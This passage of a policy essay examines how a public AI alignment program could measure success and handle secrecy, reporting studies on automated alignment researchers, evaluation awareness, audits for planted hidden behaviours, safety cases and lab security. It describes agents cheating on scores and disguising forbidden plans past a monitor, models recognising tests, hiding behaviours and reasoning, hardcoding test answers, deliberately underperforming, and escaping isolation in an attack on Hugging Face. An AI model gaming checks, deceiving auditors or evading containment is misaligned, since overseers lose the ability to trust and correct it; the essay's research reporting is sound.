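The mission could also be basic research. The National Institutes of Health work on the premise that better scientific understanding is the key to dealing with disease, and about 80 percent of their research budget goes to university laboratories. This money also trains new scientists, and alignment research has far too few of them. A government could similarly ask for a theory of when well-behaved models stop behaving well, without setting a deadline for an aligned superintelligence.

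By Levin and Maas's argument, basic research enlarges a problem's surface area, so a modest program now could make a crash program useful later. A legislature could fund several years of theory and experiments and set out in advance what would justify a much larger budget, such as a list of sub-problems that rival groups of researchers accept. The weakness of this approach is that AGI might arrive before researchers agree on such a list.

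Another reply is that researchers can already reduce many known faults in AI models, even without a complete theory. AI agents have recently begun to do some of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that, with little human help, reduces faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Around the same time, Anthropic reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

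### Ten known faults and an automated researcher

A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 act as an alignment researcher and invent training methods to reduce a fault in a smaller model. They chose ten faults for which researchers had already built tests.

| Fault | What the model does wrong |
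|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that a user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Asserts under pressure something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
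| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. In each round, an agent proposed a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on a single GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could not train on the benchmarks' questions or copy a stronger model's answers.

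The score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result a method covers:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a perfect score is 1 and training raises a model's score from 0.40 to 0.85, the method has closed 75 percent of the gap (0.45 ÷ 0.60). Chen and colleagues combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another has an ordinary average of 50 percent but a geometric mean of 30 percent. The team also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

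The agents made progress on all ten faults. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that was never disclosed to the agents. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all cases they reduced the fault in long simulated conversations designed to provoke it. Agents that optimized for only one benchmark did not find methods that generalized, which suggests that the variety of tests mattered.

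### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, with an average of two and a half years, and had written a paper on one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass that idea.

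The agents had an advantage because they could try a method, look at the score and try again, while the people had to submit an idea without seeing it tested. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores will be partly luck. On deception, Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with an average of 20 percent for six human researchers. But it adds that the agents' best method performed only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as direct, and suggest that people might refine the methods that agents find.

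The price difference may matter more than the scores. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, not counting the GPUs. For this kind of work, alignment now meets several of Levin and Maas's criteria. Feedback takes half an hour, a program can buy more attempts, and the score measures how much each attempt achieved.

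Using more agents did not produce more varied methods, though. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that already dominated the published research. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from did not improve their results, even when five agents started from five different ideas. When Chen and colleagues made agents propose more novel methods, performance in the simulated conversations improved a lot for power seeking but got worse for sycophancy. A program manager who wants agents to try different approaches in parallel would have to require it, and would sometimes get lower scores as a result.

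### Where the automated researchers stop

The study's title on Anthropic's alignment blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is broader than its method supports. The method needs a benchmark before it can start, so it applies only to well-characterized failures, not to those that are new or so rare that nobody has measured them. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each attempt to fix them would also take days. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

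One of their experiments came closer to how a company would use such a system. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 a more capable model to train, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the weaker model tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the stronger model's score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. That is an impressive result for some 2,400 training examples. But the weaker model optimized for the same simulated conversations that produced the score, and these covered only the ten faults.

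A monitor also found the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt. But the monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that the agents also failed to recognize. Chen and colleagues warn that a future agent might try much harder to avoid detection.

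Bowkis and colleagues think the main difficulty is work that has no benchmark. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, from "fuzzy" ones, such as deciding what the experiment implies about a more powerful model. On the hardest fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically wrong. Developers who train agents on human approval will therefore get research that looks right to people, and the remaining errors will be the ones people are least likely to notice. Agents built from the same model may also repeat each other's mistakes, so even if a thousand of them agree, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

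This can happen even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. It also makes the critics' original objection more serious, because a program with a large budget could soon produce alignment papers far faster than anyone can judge them. The tasks agents have done well on can be judged by a score, and a mission could set targets and deadlines for those today. Aligning a superintelligence depends much more on the fuzzy tasks. A government can buy almost unlimited labor for these, but it can't yet buy a reliable way to check the work.

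## How would the program know that it had succeeded?

The physicists of the Manhattan Project knew that their plutonium bomb worked when it exploded in the New Mexico desert, and television viewers saw that Apollo 11 had reached the moon. Technical verification, which means checking that a method has made an AI system aligned, has no test that is as conclusive. An aligned system will behave well in tests, but so will a system with other aims if it recognizes the tests and expects its developers to retrain it for bad behavior. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a system is aligned. Failing is much stronger evidence that it isn't, so a program could learn that it had not succeeded far more easily than that it had.

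### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. It used 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as coding sessions and ordinary chats. Each model read the records and answered closed questions about whether they came from a test. A question that works well for one model can work little better than guessing for another, so the team first searched for the best set of up to five questions for each model.

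The models had AUROC scores between 0.76 and 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

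This shows that models can recognize a test when asked, but not that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Li and colleagues cite other research that comes closer to showing that they do. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, voiced awareness of a test 20 percent of the time early in its training and 80 percent of the time by the end. Several groups have also found that altering the internal signals associated with test recognition changed the models' safety-relevant behavior.

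Counting how often models mention being tested gives only a lower bound on how often they recognize a test. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 percent of the time, but their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of them. Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use, because it may treat the test as a simulation without real consequences. A program therefore can't correct its test results by lowering every score by the same amount.

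Most of this evidence concerns the companies' best models, but the problem extends beyond them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families. It argues that safety benchmarks rest on the unstated assumption that behavior in tests predicts behavior in real use, and that safety claims based on these benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

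Even measurements of awareness can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, all six models rated Claude Opus 4.5's records as the most like real use. Which model produced a record explained 11 percent of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none.

### From today's models to stronger ones

Even if researchers solved this problem and could be sure that a model behaved the same way in tests as everywhere else, they would know only about the model they had tested. An alignment program has to make claims about more capable systems before anyone builds them, because people might not get a chance to correct their mistake after building the first uncontrollable superintelligence.

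The Manhattan Project once did something similar. The uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima had a simpler design than the plutonium bomb, and the project never fully tested it. The physicists trusted their calculations because experiments had already confirmed the theory behind them. Alignment researchers have no comparably reliable theory of how models change as they become more capable.

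It seems to get harder for people to follow what models are doing as the models improve. OpenAI has found this when monitoring its own models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had this difficulty with agents that already exist. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

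### Looking for a flaw that somebody planted

Researchers can test their detection methods by hiding a flaw in a model and asking other people to find it. Anthropic organized an auditing game of this kind in 2025. Four teams searched a model for a hidden objective, which was to exploit faults in the system that rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective without knowing in advance what they were looking for. In another game that year, auditors had to identify models that were deliberately underperforming, and could not do so from the models' inputs and outputs alone.

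Three out of four is encouraging, but it is one result from one model, and the teams can't repeat the test now that they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They chose 14 behaviors, including inventing citations and secretly favoring Russia's interests, and trained each into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in four ways. Half of the models learned the behavior from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all of the models not to confess, some by having them imitate evasive answers and others by also penalizing confessions.

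The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools. In the table, "automated" means another AI model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator.

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behavior |
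|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Automated user turns: the model writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling: the model has to continue an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from a standard auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: changing the model's internal signals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

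Honesty steering did harm because it often led models to admit to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Other interpretability tools did better. On models trained on documents and then on evasive answers, the five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent, but the best tools that worked from outside the model had a higher rate.

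Models trained on conversations and penalized for confessing were the hardest to audit. The investigator found their hidden behavior in 22 percent of runs on average, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If a program's auditors did no better, they would miss the flaw in 78 percent of their searches of a flawed model.

A tool could also find the right clue without helping the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. An interpretability tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

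A well-funded program would probably exceed these success rates, because the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model and a stronger one might make better use of the tools. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, since narrow training of this kind leaves recognizable traces inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that nobody knows which of their training recipes produces models most like a future frontier model.

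A program could regularly test its auditors with planted flaws. Every few months, a separate group would plant flaws in some of the program's models without telling the auditors which ones, then publish the share that the auditors found. Anyone reading a clean audit could then judge how far to trust it. This would cost little compared with training the models, and it seems like one of the best investments a program could make.

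### When managers fund what they can score

A program director has to show the legislature progress every year. A higher benchmark score is easy to show, but a theorist who has spent two years finding out why a promising idea fails has no comparable result to present. Even a well-meaning director might therefore move money toward work that raises the score. Other researchers will then choose projects that can raise benchmark scores, and the August 2026 study of automated researchers suggests that AI agents could do this quickly and cheaply.

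An invented example shows how misleading the result could be. A program has a benchmark for faults that appear in short conversations, and these make up 30 percent of what it is supposed to fix. The other 70 percent are failures during long independent work, or in situations that a model knows are real, and no test exists for them. At the start, models score 40 out of 100 on the benchmark. If somebody could score the rest, they would get 20. The true score is the weighted average:

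0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 20 = 26

The director shifts most of the budget to the faults on the benchmark, and after three years the score has doubled to 80. Meanwhile the untested part has slipped from 20 to 15, because fewer people are working on it and the newer models are harder to supervise. The true score is now:

0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 15 = 34.5

The program announces that it has doubled its score, but its true score has risen by only about a third. Even that figure overstates its progress if a single kind of failure could be catastrophic, because success then depends on the program's weakest area, which has got worse.

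Real measures of alignment have this weakness too. In September 2026 OpenAI advised developers to track whether models recognize tests and to set thresholds that would block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is sensible, but a developer could get under such a threshold by training a model to stop mentioning tests, which would make the problem harder to see. A model penalized for its reasoning may learn to hide it. OpenAI seems to know about this danger, since it also advised against letting automated graders see a model's reasoning.

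*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that the total amount of evaluation awareness is an unreliable target even if everyone is honest. Models that suspect a test can interpret it in several ways and act differently as a result. For example, a model is more likely to comply with a request if it thinks the request is a test of its capabilities. A program could therefore reduce total awareness without making the interpretation that matters most any less common.

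Counting accidents would not avoid the problem. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a program's count fell from 80 to 40, its models might have improved, or its monitors might have become worse at catching incidents.

A director could at least limit the damage by reserving a fixed share of the budget for problems that have no benchmark. Experienced researchers, who are in short supply, would have to spend much of their time reading that work to judge it.

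### Milestones that could be missed

A legislature could also release the money in stages and require the program to reach a milestone before each one. OpenAI has proposed a similar approach to AI development. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behavior.

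OpenAI wants to set these limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity measures only capability, so somebody would still have to decide which safeguards are sufficient, which is the harder half of the proposal.

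The most useful milestones for an alignment program would be predictions. Before a company finished training its next model, the program's researchers would write down which of their methods would still work on it and where the others would fail. A missed prediction would be hard to present as a success. If the researchers were right about several generations in a row, people would have some reason to trust them about the next, and if not, the program would find out while the models were still weak enough for mistakes to be survivable. Superintelligence might differ from earlier models more than those models differ from one another, so a good record might not carry over to it. But the predictions would still test the claim the program most needs to make, that its methods will work on more capable models.

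### Teams paid to prove the program wrong

In most sciences, rivals try to refute an important result. An alignment program could give independent teams its models and data and pay them for finding mistakes. OpenAI began a version of this in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the terms. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers:

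1. Training did not reward models for subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

This is a better target than a benchmark, because each claim could be false and an assessor can look for evidence in many places. The third claim relies on records of real work, where a model has fewer signs that it is being tested. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good. Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

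The access falls well short of what Altman promised in September, when he said assessors would have the same kind of access as employees. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI chooses which of its staff Apollo's team may talk to and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. Apollo may publish unfavorable findings, but it can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but pointed out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

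The director of a public program might also want to impose similar terms, to protect a budget and a reputation. The legislature could prevent this by paying the refuting teams separately and giving them a legal right to the program's records. Even then, a failure to refute a claim would be good evidence for it only if the teams were skilled enough to find real flaws, which is another reason to test them regularly with planted ones.

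### Mathematical guarantees

Evaluation awareness wouldn't affect a proof, because a proof doesn't depend on how a model behaves during testing. But ARIA's Safeguarded AI program is pursuing guarantees that would hold only if people have correctly described the system's surroundings and the safety requirements. That may be possible for software that balances an electricity grid, where engineers know the equations and can state which voltages are dangerous. Nobody knows how to do it for a general assistant whose surroundings include people.

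A proof can also be correct but prove the wrong property. If OpenAI had proved in 2016 that its boat-racing system would get the highest possible score, the boat would still have driven in circles instead of finishing the race. Guarantees could therefore be a checkable success for narrow systems, and could even justify using them in place of general ones for some dangerous jobs, but they would not show that a frontier model was aligned.

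### Safety cases

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, a program would have to combine several. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a model will not sabotage its developers' work, and breaks it down into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. A critic can then challenge a particular step. If the argument depends on good behavior in tests, it also has to give a reason to think that the model did not recognize that it was being tested.

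On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Several senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review it, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The leaders in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responded to a serious safety alert in time, the run would stop automatically.

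These rules would be better than starting a run without them, but they apply only to training, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. The reviewers also work for the company whose run they would be stopping. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody planned. For a newly trained model, an alignment researcher has nothing like the known physics and long records of part failures that an aircraft engineer can cite, and a legislator reading a well-organized safety case might not notice.

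A safety case can also succeed without alignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes protecting the public with layers that include alignment, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. If the other layers are strong enough, a developer can argue that a model is safe to use even though nobody knows what it would do without them. That is a good reason to build those layers, but the argument gets weaker as models get better at defeating them. An alignment program should therefore have to make a separate case that its model would behave well if the other layers failed. Otherwise it could take credit for safety that those layers provided.

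## Should the research be secret or open?

Outside critics can challenge a safety case only if the program lets them read it, and the two historical models take opposite approaches to openness. General Groves divided the Manhattan Project's knowledge into compartments, so that most workers knew only what they needed for their own task, whereas CERN has to publish its results. An alignment program could not follow both rules for the same information, but it would hold several kinds, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others.

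### Weights, methods and findings

The case for secrecy is clearest for model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) explained that the weights are the product of everything a developer has spent on compute, data and research. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but a thief who had its weights and knew its basic structure could have run it for less than half a cent per 750 words. Nobody could undo the leak, just as nobody can take back an openly released model.

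Keeping weights secret mainly hinders interpretability researchers, but they can do much of their work on older or openly released models. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets, because they take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice, and because most people who use a model never need access to its weights.

The choice between secrecy and openness is harder for methods that make systems both safer and more capable. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, while stolen weights provide only one model. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's ratings. Anyone who had stolen RLHF before its inventors published it could have made all their later language models more useful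 and better aligned. An alignment program would want its rivals to have the better alignment without the extra usefulness, but RLHF provides both. Secrecy may also delay rivals only briefly, because they can discover the same method independently, sometimes within weeks.

The case for secrecy is weakest for safety findings. If researchers discover that a model deceives its users, or that a popular test misses a fault, every developer needs to know, and the discovery is usually little help in building a stronger model. But an explanation of how to break a model's safeguards also helps attackers, and a test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon may contain knowledge about such weapons. Published detection methods might also end up in the training data of later models, which could then learn what auditors look for. Software security researchers often report dangerous findings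 to the developer first and publish them once there has been time for a fix. An alignment program could do the same with broken safeguards, and could publish the results of tests for weapons knowledge without the tests themselves.

### Guarding secrets from a state

RAND sorts security into five levels by the kind of attacker a system can probably withstand. It designed the levels for model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended them to methods with the help of 20 experts. The right-hand column gives examples of what each level adds to protect methods.

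| Level | Attacker | Added protection for methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Software that detects intruders on important devices |
| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a hostile employee | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff, no personal devices |
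| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's support | Encryption between compartments, limits on foreign travel, review of publications |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and a state's support | No remote work, living quarters on site, nobody in more than one top compartment |

A public program that held frontier models would presumably attract attackers of the last kind. Even level 5 is defined only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of their operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an early attempt at a detailed standard for this level. It cites US government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence and for equipment whose radio emissions could reveal secrets.

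Companies seem to have been far from this. In *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centers and weights, Lisa Thiergart said weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which would fail even level 2. Brundage said existing AI data centers were either large and insecure or small and secure. Some chips have a protected area that is harder to steal from, but he said a full-size model would not fit into it. It would therefore make sense for governments to pay for large, secure data centers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think developers might need government help with some of the measures at the top two levels.

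More money would do less to protect methods than to protect weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal methods, and the experts at their workshop worried most about people. Even an amateur could steal methods with the help of a former employee or a stolen password. An important idea can be short enough to explain in a conversation, and participants said that even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. An AI coding assistant with access to all of a program's code might also reveal one team's work to another. A program might reasonably aim to protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2.

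### What compartments would cost

Suppose a program has 200 researchers. If they can all talk to each other, there are 19,900 pairs in which one person might notice the other's mistake. If the director divides them into ten compartments of 20, only 1,900 pairs remain. A spy in one compartment would have access to only a tenth of the work, but each researcher would have about 90 percent fewer colleagues who could catch mistakes, and nobody outside the program could check the work.

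Compartmentalizing the work was less risky for the bomb builders, because a test explosion would reveal any serious mistake that the compartments had hidden. Even so, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, insisted that its scientists be free to discuss the whole design with each other. Those scientists included Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy. Alignment has no test as conclusive as an explosion, so a program depends much more on people who can find flaws in its reasoning. Neuroscientists were able to force the Human Brain Project to change course because they knew what it was doing.

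Compartments would also hinder the research. Someone investigating why a model deceives people may need to know what data it saw, which behavior its developers rewarded and how it works internally. At level 5, this information could be split among three compartments with no staff in common. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this rule particularly challenging for AI, because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

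The restrictions on private life could also make hiring harder, because few experienced alignment researchers would want to live on site and ask permission to travel. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly agreed that such measures increase security and are expensive, but disagreed about whether any particular organization's secrets justify them.

### Critics inside a closed program

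A secret program would have to rely on its own staff and overseers for criticism. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how this might work if the US government took control of AGI development, but does not argue that it should. Only a small part of the plan is about protecting information. The data centers would be air-gapped, and a unit tracking rival states' progress would prepare for the theft of model weights.

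Most of the plan is about getting bad news to people who can act on it:

- Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after set increases in compute, and whenever a model showed a dangerous capability from an agreed list.
- Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run briefly, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people.
- Employees could take a dispute about safety to an expert panel outside their chain of command, as staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. A representative could argue the case for them so that they stayed anonymous.
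- A civilian board of technical experts would have legal power to refuse approval for risky steps.
- Separate teams would audit the project's safety work and estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants research on how to verify international agreements, and limits on using AI to speed up the project's own research.

Most of this would improve an open program as well. The panel could be especially useful in a secret one, where an employee who disagrees with a manager can't ask a colleague at another university for an opinion. But the panel hears only the objections that insiders have thought of, and the board sees mainly what the staff report. If everyone in the project shares a mistaken assumption, all of these checks could miss it. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that, according to the US Office of Special Counsel, it is "untested" whether existing law protects employees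 who use this kind of dissent channel.

### What openness would cost

The price of publishing depends on how much a safety method helps people build stronger models. Between 2012 and 2023, according to an estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That gives a rough way to express what rivals would gain from a publication, in months of ordinary progress:

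months gained = 8 × log₂(compute needed before ÷ compute needed after)

A safety method that halved the compute needed would save rivals eight months. If it cut compute by 10 percent, it would save them 8 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.9) months, or about five weeks. A test that reveals a fault without changing how anyone trains a model would save them no time. The gain would be smaller if rivals were about to discover the method themselves, and larger if the method made something possible that no amount of compute had achieved before. The pace of progress may also have changed since 2023.

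Publishing most alignment research would probably save rivals only days or weeks. That is a small drawback if a method would make every developer's models safer, including those of the least careful. A program could therefore publish by default and hold back the few methods that it estimates would help rivals a great deal. The researchers who want to publish should not make this estimate themselves, since they would have a reason to keep it low.

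### When the isolation fails

More than once in 2026, developers' isolation measures failed and AI models under test reached outside systems. The best-known case was the attack on Hugging Face. These failures suggest that experiments with highly capable agents need stronger isolation than leading companies had been using.

The experiments do not necessarily need a public facility. A law could require companies to meet the same standard and admit the same inspectors, and a government laboratory can also misconfigure a network. A public site makes more sense for experiments that a company has no reason to run or should not run near its products, such as the deliberate training of dangerous models that Hammond proposes.

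High security against theft, which RAND's levels describe, would not solve this problem by itself, because testers also have to keep the model from escaping. An air gap helps prevent both, but it limits what researchers can learn. Many agents are meant to browse the web and send messages, so an isolated laboratory would have to build an imitation of the internet for them. A capable model might recognize the imitation and behave differently. Researchers would still need evidence from agents in real use, which they would monitor closely instead of fully isolating.

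There is little reason to hide accidents, whoever runs the experiments. Other developers could learn from the Hugging Face attack because outside investigators published what they found. If a secret facility hid a similar accident, other laboratories might make the same mistake.

### What rival states could share

Openness is harder when a partner might use the results against you. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates four risks of working with a rival in each of four research areas. The work could advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival in particular, reveal other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

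| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps the rival in particular | Reveals sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as rules for reporting incidents | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification, such as checking how much compute a training run used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
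| Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that protocols and verification are easier to share than evaluations and infrastructure, but they did not rank the areas further. They also did not want states to give up on sharing evaluations and infrastructure.

Protocols are the safest because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification confirms a claim about a system without improving the system, and the parties can agree beforehand which facts they will check. A rival might still plant a hidden flaw in a jointly built verification tool and later use it to fake the result. Developing the tool in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make this harder.

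Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get the best performance from a model, and the tricks they use, such as asking it to "think step by step", can also improve products. Tests of dangerous skills may also require knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. Shared infrastructure is riskier still because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train other models. However, partners who share the cluster have a better chance of noticing misuse.

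Bucknall and colleagues did not rate alignment or interpretability methods, which would be among the main products of an alignment program, but their four questions still help in assessing them. A tool for examining an older model would probably carry little risk, while a new method like RLHF would do badly on the question about capabilities.

The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In AI safety, American researchers have collaborated with China more often than with any other foreign country since 2017, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.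 A fully secret program would put some of that collaboration at risk.

### Mixed designs

Several proposals for a CERN for AI combine open research with closed parts. The simplest arrangement is to publish the results and keep the model's weights private, roughly as Ho and colleagues planned for their AI Safety Project. But outsiders can't repeat an experiment they read about if they don't have the model. The program could let them run their own versions of the experiment on its computers without giving them the weights.

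The Centre for Future Generations would divide the European laboratory into two tracks, one funding open work with universities and companies and the other employing in-house teams for research that needs tighter security. Membership could have tiers, so that the program could grow without automatically giving sensitive technology to countries admitted later. But a country in the lower tier would have less reason to pay for the program or to believe safety claims it couldn't check. There would also be pressure to move a project into the closed track just when its results became important.

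Brundage wants the project to secure its model weights at the highest level while remaining open to outside scrutiny. The project would not be hidden, and outside scientists would have much better access to its best models than they have now.

He is less sure about methods. He would try out compartments, but he accepts that they might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project, which would then have to rely on having more compute than its rivals. He also wants staff to know exactly who can change a model's goals, so that they could quickly disprove a false statement by their leaders. Compartments would make this harder, since employees can contradict a claim only if they know the facts behind it.

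All of these designs give someone the power to decide that a result is too dangerous to publish. A director could use that power to protect the public from a dangerous method, or to hide evidence that the program is failing. The legislature could appoint a small panel with security clearances to review every result the director withholds. The panel could publish how many results it reviewed, how many it ordered the program to release, and the general reason for keeping each of the others secret.

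## Would a central project slow the AI race or join it?

Other countries will judge a large alignment program by what they can see, and one that trains frontier models needs the same chips, data centers and engineers as an attempt to build superintelligence first. Such a program could slow the race by giving careful people a lead, or it could become one more competitor. A program that only does research has much less effect either way, so most of the debate is about programs that build frontier models or take that work over from companies.

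### The case for a single project

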